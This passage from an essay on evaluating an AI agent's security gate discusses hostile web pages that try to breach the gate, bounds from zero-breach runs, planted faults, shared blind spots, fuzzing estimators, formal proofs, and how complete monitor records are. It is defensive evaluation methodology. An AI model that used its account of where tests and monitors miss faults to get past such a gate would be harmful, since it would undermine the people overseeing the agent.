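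A test planned in advance can still use a faulty measure or a check that cannot fail. Moutesidis measured the agent's findings against a list of 20 known flaws, fixed beforehand, but the list counted one login flaw twice. Removing the duplicate lowered the median share found from 25 to 21.1 percent with the review stage and from 20 to 15.8 percent without it. Hickey, who also fixed predictions before the runs, later found that a meter for some models had left out the work of subordinate agents, so the published figures had understated the cost of the method under test.

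Plans also have to change sometimes. After two incidents in the second study, Moutesidis added a safety instruction to the prompts for both conditions and recorded the change. After many of the verdicts were known, Hickey added an analysis of how often the agents' programs were correct, and labelled it as a late addition. Readers can then give these parts less weight. Unless someone else holds the records, readers still have to trust that the tester didn't run the experiment privately first and register only a version that worked.

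### Who chooses the planted faults

Planted faults are open to the same objection as attacks written by the gate's designer. Someone has to think of them, and a tester will probably plant the kinds of faults that the test already looks for. Hickey's test suites caught all 44 planted faults, but Hickey calls this "a ceiling, not a strength" because the same project wrote the faults alongside the tests. Kim likewise claims that the tests are sensitive only to the declared set of faults.

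Using authors who haven't seen the test answers part of the objection. The five agents that couldn't see the checkers found faults that the damaging program couldn't reach, and Philipp's outside reviewer got past a repair that had stopped the known attack. But Philipp's supposedly independent agents nearly all used the same model, so they may have shared its blind spots. In the study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the authors who hadn't seen the test worked from each task's written purpose, so they were unlikely to test unwritten requirements.

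A new family of defects addresses another part, because the test has not yet been adjusted to it. The 14 wrongly accepted pieces of work are strong evidence that this matters. However, the same authors devised both families, and both changed only the agents' work. The self-attested checks were in the surrounding software, so neither family could have revealed them, however many defects it included.

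Real past faults avoid some of the bias, since nobody invented them to suit the test. Chen's copy of the database fault is one example. The gate's tester could put back the fault that Jing repaired, which let malformed commands through. A history of faults is still a biased sample, because it contains only the ones someone noticed.

These answers work best together, but they only reduce the circularity and don't remove it. The tester could give a second author the boundary claim and the source code, but not the hostile pages, and ask for faults in the gate, the recorder and the comparison program. A third author could prepare another family and withhold it until the test is finished. The tester should run that family once and publish the number of misses before repairing anything. To measure again after the repairs, the tester needs a new family.

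## What surviving the tests establishes

Suppose none of the outside tester's 200 hostile pages causes a breach, the disk and network records are complete, and the test has caught most of the faults planted in copies of the gate. This result puts an upper bound on how often pages like these succeed and may give the developer a reason to trust the gate more, but it can't prove the boundary claim.

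### An upper bound from zero breaches

Let *q* be the probability that a page from this tester causes a breach. If the runs are independent, the probability of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the value of *q* at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5 percent:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 200, the bound is 1.5 percent. If such pages succeeded more often than that, the tester would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one breach. The bound is close enough to 3/n for a quick estimate.

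Only 40 of the pages caused a breach with the gate off, and for n = 40 the bound is 7.2 percent. The 1.5 percent bound applies to the agent and the gate together, on all pages of this kind, including those that would have failed without the gate. The 7.2 percent bound is a better measure of the gate itself because it covers only attacks that work without the gate. A gate that lets through one such attack in 14 could still have produced the same clean result.

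The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Kravchenko and colleagues' 600 clean runs with APPA were not, because they repeated 20 workflows. Six hundred independent runs would give a bound of 0.5 percent. If every repetition of a workflow ended the same way, there would be only 20 separate results and the bound would be 13.9 percent. The right figure is somewhere in between, depending on how much the repetitions vary.

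The weaker claim that an attacker with 1,000 runs has less than a 5 percent chance of success needs far more evidence than this. If the attacker's pages resemble the tester's, the success rate per run must be below about 0.005 percent, and showing that takes about 58,000 clean runs. Run one after another at an hour each, they would take nearly seven years.

### An attacker who chooses

The bound applies to pages written the way the tester wrote them, but an attacker looks for a page that causes a breach. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the pages a tester might write causes one. A tester who tries 200 of them at random has a 2 percent chance of finding a breach, and needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 percent chance. An attacker who has read the gate's source code and noticed the missing rule may need only one try.

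An adversarial search imitates this attacker better, but its runs are not independent, because each page depends on the results of earlier ones. The formula therefore applies to whole searches, not to single runs. If five separate searches of 200 runs each find nothing, n is 5 and the bound is 45 percent. Those 1,000 clean runs could have come from a searcher who succeeds in almost half of all searches.

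### Severity and detection power

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. Passing one requires that the data fit the claim and that the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. Two hundred clean runs fit the claim that the boundary holds. They meet the second requirement only if the test's detection power *d*, the probability that it would have found a breach if the boundary were breachable, is high.

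The earlier arithmetic on clean self-tests was an instance of Bayes' theorem. For the general form, let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the boundary is sound. A sound boundary always survives, assuming the test raises no false alarms, and a breachable one survives with probability 1 − d. After a clean result, the probability that the boundary is sound is therefore:

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

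With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, this is 0.53, so the test has barely changed the estimate. With d = 0.9, it is 0.91. Both tests could produce the same report, with the same number of runs and no breaches.

Mayo assesses how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, rather than assigning the claim a probability. The formula illustrates one reason for her caution. Someone who starts with p = 0.9 and runs a test with d = 0 still ends with 0.9, which looks like a good result although the test contributed nothing.

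Testers can avoid this by reporting only how much a clean result changes the odds that the boundary is sound. It multiplies those odds by 1/(1 − d), which is 1.1 for d = 0.1 and 10 for d = 0.9. Readers can apply this factor to their own starting odds. Even odds may be generous, given that Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 published defences they attacked. A reader who starts with a 5 percent probability that the boundary is sound reaches only 34 percent after a clean test with d = 0.9.

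Detection power also varies with the fault, so the *d* in the formula is an average over all the faults the gate might have, weighted by how likely each one is. Two hundred random pages have an 87 percent chance of exposing a gate that fails on 1 page in 100. The chance falls to 18 percent for a gate that fails on 1 page in 1,000, and to 2 percent for 1 in 10,000. The 200 pages are a severe test for common weaknesses, but they can easily miss rare ones, so passing them is only weak evidence that the gate has no weakness at all.

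### Tests with the same blind spot

Ten clean tests of the same kind are less convincing than they seem if the testers share blind spots, and Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests testers often will.

To see the effect, suppose that 40 percent of breachable gates have a fault that no test of this kind can detect, perhaps because all the testers judge breaches from the disk and the fault leaks data over the network. Each test finds any other fault with a probability of five sixths. A single test then has a power of 0.6 × 5/6, or 50 percent. The table starts from even odds that the gate is sound:

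| Clean tests | Power if misses are unrelated | Probability that the gate is sound | Power with the shared blind spot | Probability that the gate is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 60% | 71% |

With the shared blind spot, the last eight tests add almost nothing.

### Estimating detection power

Nobody can measure *d* directly, because that would require a representative collection of breachable gates with unknown faults. Testers can instead estimate it by planting faults in copies of the gate. If the whole test catches 18 of 20 planted faults, the estimate of *d* is 90 percent, but with so few faults the one-sided 95 percent lower bound is about 72 percent. If the gate was equally likely to be sound or breachable before the test, these two values of *d* imply that a clean result raises the probability that it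 is sound to between 78 and 91 percent.

This calculation assumes that real faults are about as hard to find as the planted ones. It will overestimate the power if the test has already been repaired using the planted faults, as happened with the first set that Bhardwaj and colleagues used.

Two testers can also estimate each other's power by testing an early version of the gate that is known to be weak. Suppose tester A finds 12 ways through it, tester B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12, which suggests a power of 50 percent for B, and A found 6 of B's 10, which suggests 60 percent for A. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20, of which the two have found 16. But if both tend to find the same easy faults, the overlap will be large, and they will underestimate how many remain.

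### What the rate of discovery reveals

A search that finds no breach still shows how often it turns up something new. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies this idea to fuzzing, which automatically tests a program with huge numbers of generated inputs. He borrowed his methods from ecologists, who estimate how many species a survey has missed. In his main example, a species is a path through the program's code, combined with whether the program crashed.

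Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and it caused no crash. His main hypothesis is that the rare species already found contain almost all the available information about those still missing. If many paths have appeared exactly once, there are probably many more that have not appeared yet. The Good-Turing estimator uses this to give the probability that the next input will reveal a new path:

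U = f₁ / n

The estimated probability that the next input exercises a new path is U = f₁/*n*, where f₁ is the number of paths exercised exactly once and *n* is the number of inputs. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and exercised 447 paths exactly once, so U was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the counts were 124.8 million inputs and 95 paths, so U was about 0.8 in a million. A first crash would count as a new path, so U is also an upper bound on the probability that the next input causes one. Böhme calls this probability the residual risk.

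If the inputs were independent, the formula for zero breaches would give a much smaller upper bound on the risk of a crash, about 3 in 63.6 million after 12 hours. The discovery rate is more useful for judging how much of the program's behaviour the search has not yet reached. Another estimator, Chao1, gives the number of missing paths as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of paths seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours f₂ was 70, which gives about 1,430 missing paths beyond the 4,944 already found. AFL had therefore covered an estimated 78 percent of the paths it could reach.

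After 24 hours the estimate was 98 percent, which implies a total of about 5,200 paths. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392, so the estimated total was slightly too low.

Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor, who argued that no amount of fuzzing justifies any confidence that a program has no vulnerability. He replies that testing can show, with a certain likelihood, that bugs are absent. His figures concern the share of inputs that trigger a bug, so they can support a claim that allows a small risk. The gate's designer claims that no such input exists, and Hamlet and Taylor's objection still holds for that kind of claim.

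The estimates also depend on several assumptions:

- *The way of choosing inputs stays the same.* Fuzzers like AFL learn from earlier inputs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, show that the chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during a search, so a low estimate today may be too low for tomorrow. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, report that earlier evaluations found systematic underestimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach. They suspect this feedback is the cause and plan to test the idea by switching it off.
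- *Discoveries are unrelated.* In reality, an input that enters a new part of a program may reach a thousand new pieces of code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which one such input raises the Good-Turing estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They count the inputs that contain a unique discovery instead of the discoveries themselves, which gives 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of the older method's.
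- *The test recognises a breach.* AFL needed a separate tool that turned hidden memory errors into crashes.
- *The claim stays within the fuzzer's range.* Böhme notes that his statistics apply only to inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files.

The estimators are also difficult to check, because nobody knows how much of a large real program is reachable. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose generating artificial programs for which this amount is known. For real programs, they plan to group the same data into intervals of different lengths, such as 15 and 60 minutes. The grouping should not affect the estimate, so a large change would indicate that the estimator is unreliable.

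For the gate, a species could be the branch of its code that a run exercises, together with whether the run causes a breach. If 25 of 1,000 runs each exercised a branch that no other run did, the next run has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of exercising a new one. If the last 300 runs added nothing new, more runs by the same searcher are probably not worth doing. The tester should then try a different searcher before concluding that the gate is sound.

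### Proof and its model

A proof covers every permitted input rather than a sample. Suppose a program multiplies a number of items by 16 and stores the result in 32 bits, which can hold values up to 2³² − 1. If an earlier check limits the number of items to 2²⁸ − 1, the product is at most 2³² − 16, so none of the 268 million permitted values can cause an overflow, whichever one an attacker chooses. Blain (2026), in *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, uses an automatic solver to prove statements of this kind about C and C++ code, and recommends such checks for the sandboxes that contain AI models.

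The proof applies to the formula given to the solver. Blain, whose company develops the verification tool, acknowledges that the published formulas simplify the relevant arithmetic and do not model whole programs. A correct proof about a design may also fail to protect its implementation. Böhme recalls that in July 2017 a thief took $31 million on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, by exploiting a flaw in the implementation of a formally verified protocol.

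Image recognition has a well-developed form of proof called certified robustness. A certificate guarantees that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. One common technique, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the image many times and takes the most frequent answer. The certified distance is:

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

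Here σ is the strength of the noise, *a* is a lower bound on how often the top answer appears, *b* is an upper bound for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the distance is 0.64. Because *a* and *b* are estimated from samples, this certificate holds only with high probability. Other techniques give exact guarantees, but need far more computation on large models.

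Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates of this kind do not yet make a model secure. One problem is that a certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label would receive a certificate for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, which then guarantees that the wrong answer is stable.

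The certificate's coverage also depends on how it measures a change. Suppose a photograph has 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the certificate covers every change with a total size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) below 1. An attacker changes each of the 150,528 values by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Nobody would notice, but the total size is about 1.5, so the certificate does not cover this change. Rotating the image may also fall outside the guarantee.

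Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee is still an improvement, but worry that the word "guaranteed" will lead users to neglect other protections. They also point out that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. These are good reasons to describe certificates carefully and restrict access to them, but they don't show that the proofs are worthless. Within its stated range, a certificate ends the cycle in which each new attack defeats the previous defence, which no number of failed attacks can do.

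Proof and testing therefore work best on different parts of the gate. The designer could try to prove that whenever the path check allows a write, the resolved path is inside /work. A tester would then concentrate on the proof's assumptions, for example that the operating system resolves the path the same way and that no other program changes a link between the check and the write. In the earlier example, ten tests left 40 percent of breachable gates undetected. If a proof ruled out half of those faults, the probability that the gate is sound would rise from 71 to 83 percent, a much larger increase than another ten tests would give.

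### What others need to attempt a refutation

All of these figures depend on records that outsiders rarely see. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a way to score whether the records of an agent's run are sufficient to reconstruct the decision behind a safety claim. The metric covers eight properties:

- what the agent did
- what permission it had
- what the monitor saw
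- which policy was in force
- who or what was responsible
- whether someone could replay the decision under changed conditions
- whether the evidence is enough for this particular claim
- whether signs of a test could have influenced the agent

The score for each property is the share of required items that the record contains. For permission, the items are the requested action, the verdict, the rule applied and the authority behind it. If the gate's log lists only commands and verdicts, permission scores 2/4, or 0.5. If the record contains all four items about the agent's action but only one of three about what the monitor saw, those properties score 1 and 0.33. The average of the three scores is 0.61, but Solozobov's main summary figure is the lowest score among the properties that the claim needs, here 0.33, so a complete record of the action cannot make up for an incomplete record of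 what the monitor saw.

The published software is simpler than this design. It averages 12 checks, each worth 1, 0.5 or 0. Four existing records scored between 0.458 and 0.833. Solozobov also constructed two records of the same customer-service exchange, both marked as successful. The bare version scored 0.542, and a release check blocked it. The other version, which also identified the exact model, the scoring program and the monitor, scored 0.667 and passed. None of the records contained everything needed to replay a decision under changed conditions.

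The demonstration is small, and Solozobov alone decided which items to require. Two of the 12 checks give credit for text that does not come from the run, which slightly inflates the scores. Two public records both scored 0.458 but were missing different items, so the list of gaps is more informative than the total. The metric measures only whether evidence is available, so a claim can have complete records and still be false.

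To attack the claim about the gate, outsiders need more than a reconstruction of past runs. Besides the details of the search, the tester should publish:

- *The claim and the system:* the threat model, the forbidden effects, and the exact versions of the gate, the model and the tools.
- *Every run:* all the pages, including those that failed, crashed or never reached the gate, with the results of the same pages when the gate was off.
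- *The evidence:* the proposed commands, the disk and network records, and the program that judged them.
- *The test's own misses:* the planted faults, which of them the test failed to catch, and who wrote them.
- *Shared assumptions:* what any proof leaves out, and which models, lists or equipment the supposedly separate tests had in common.
- *A way to continue:* a sealed copy of the environment in which someone else can run page 1,001.

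Some of this material could help real attackers, and a company may not want to release its code. The company can give the sensitive parts to selected outsiders under an agreement that lets them publish their verdict. Those outsiders will need the gate's source code, because the boundary claim covers an attacker who has it.
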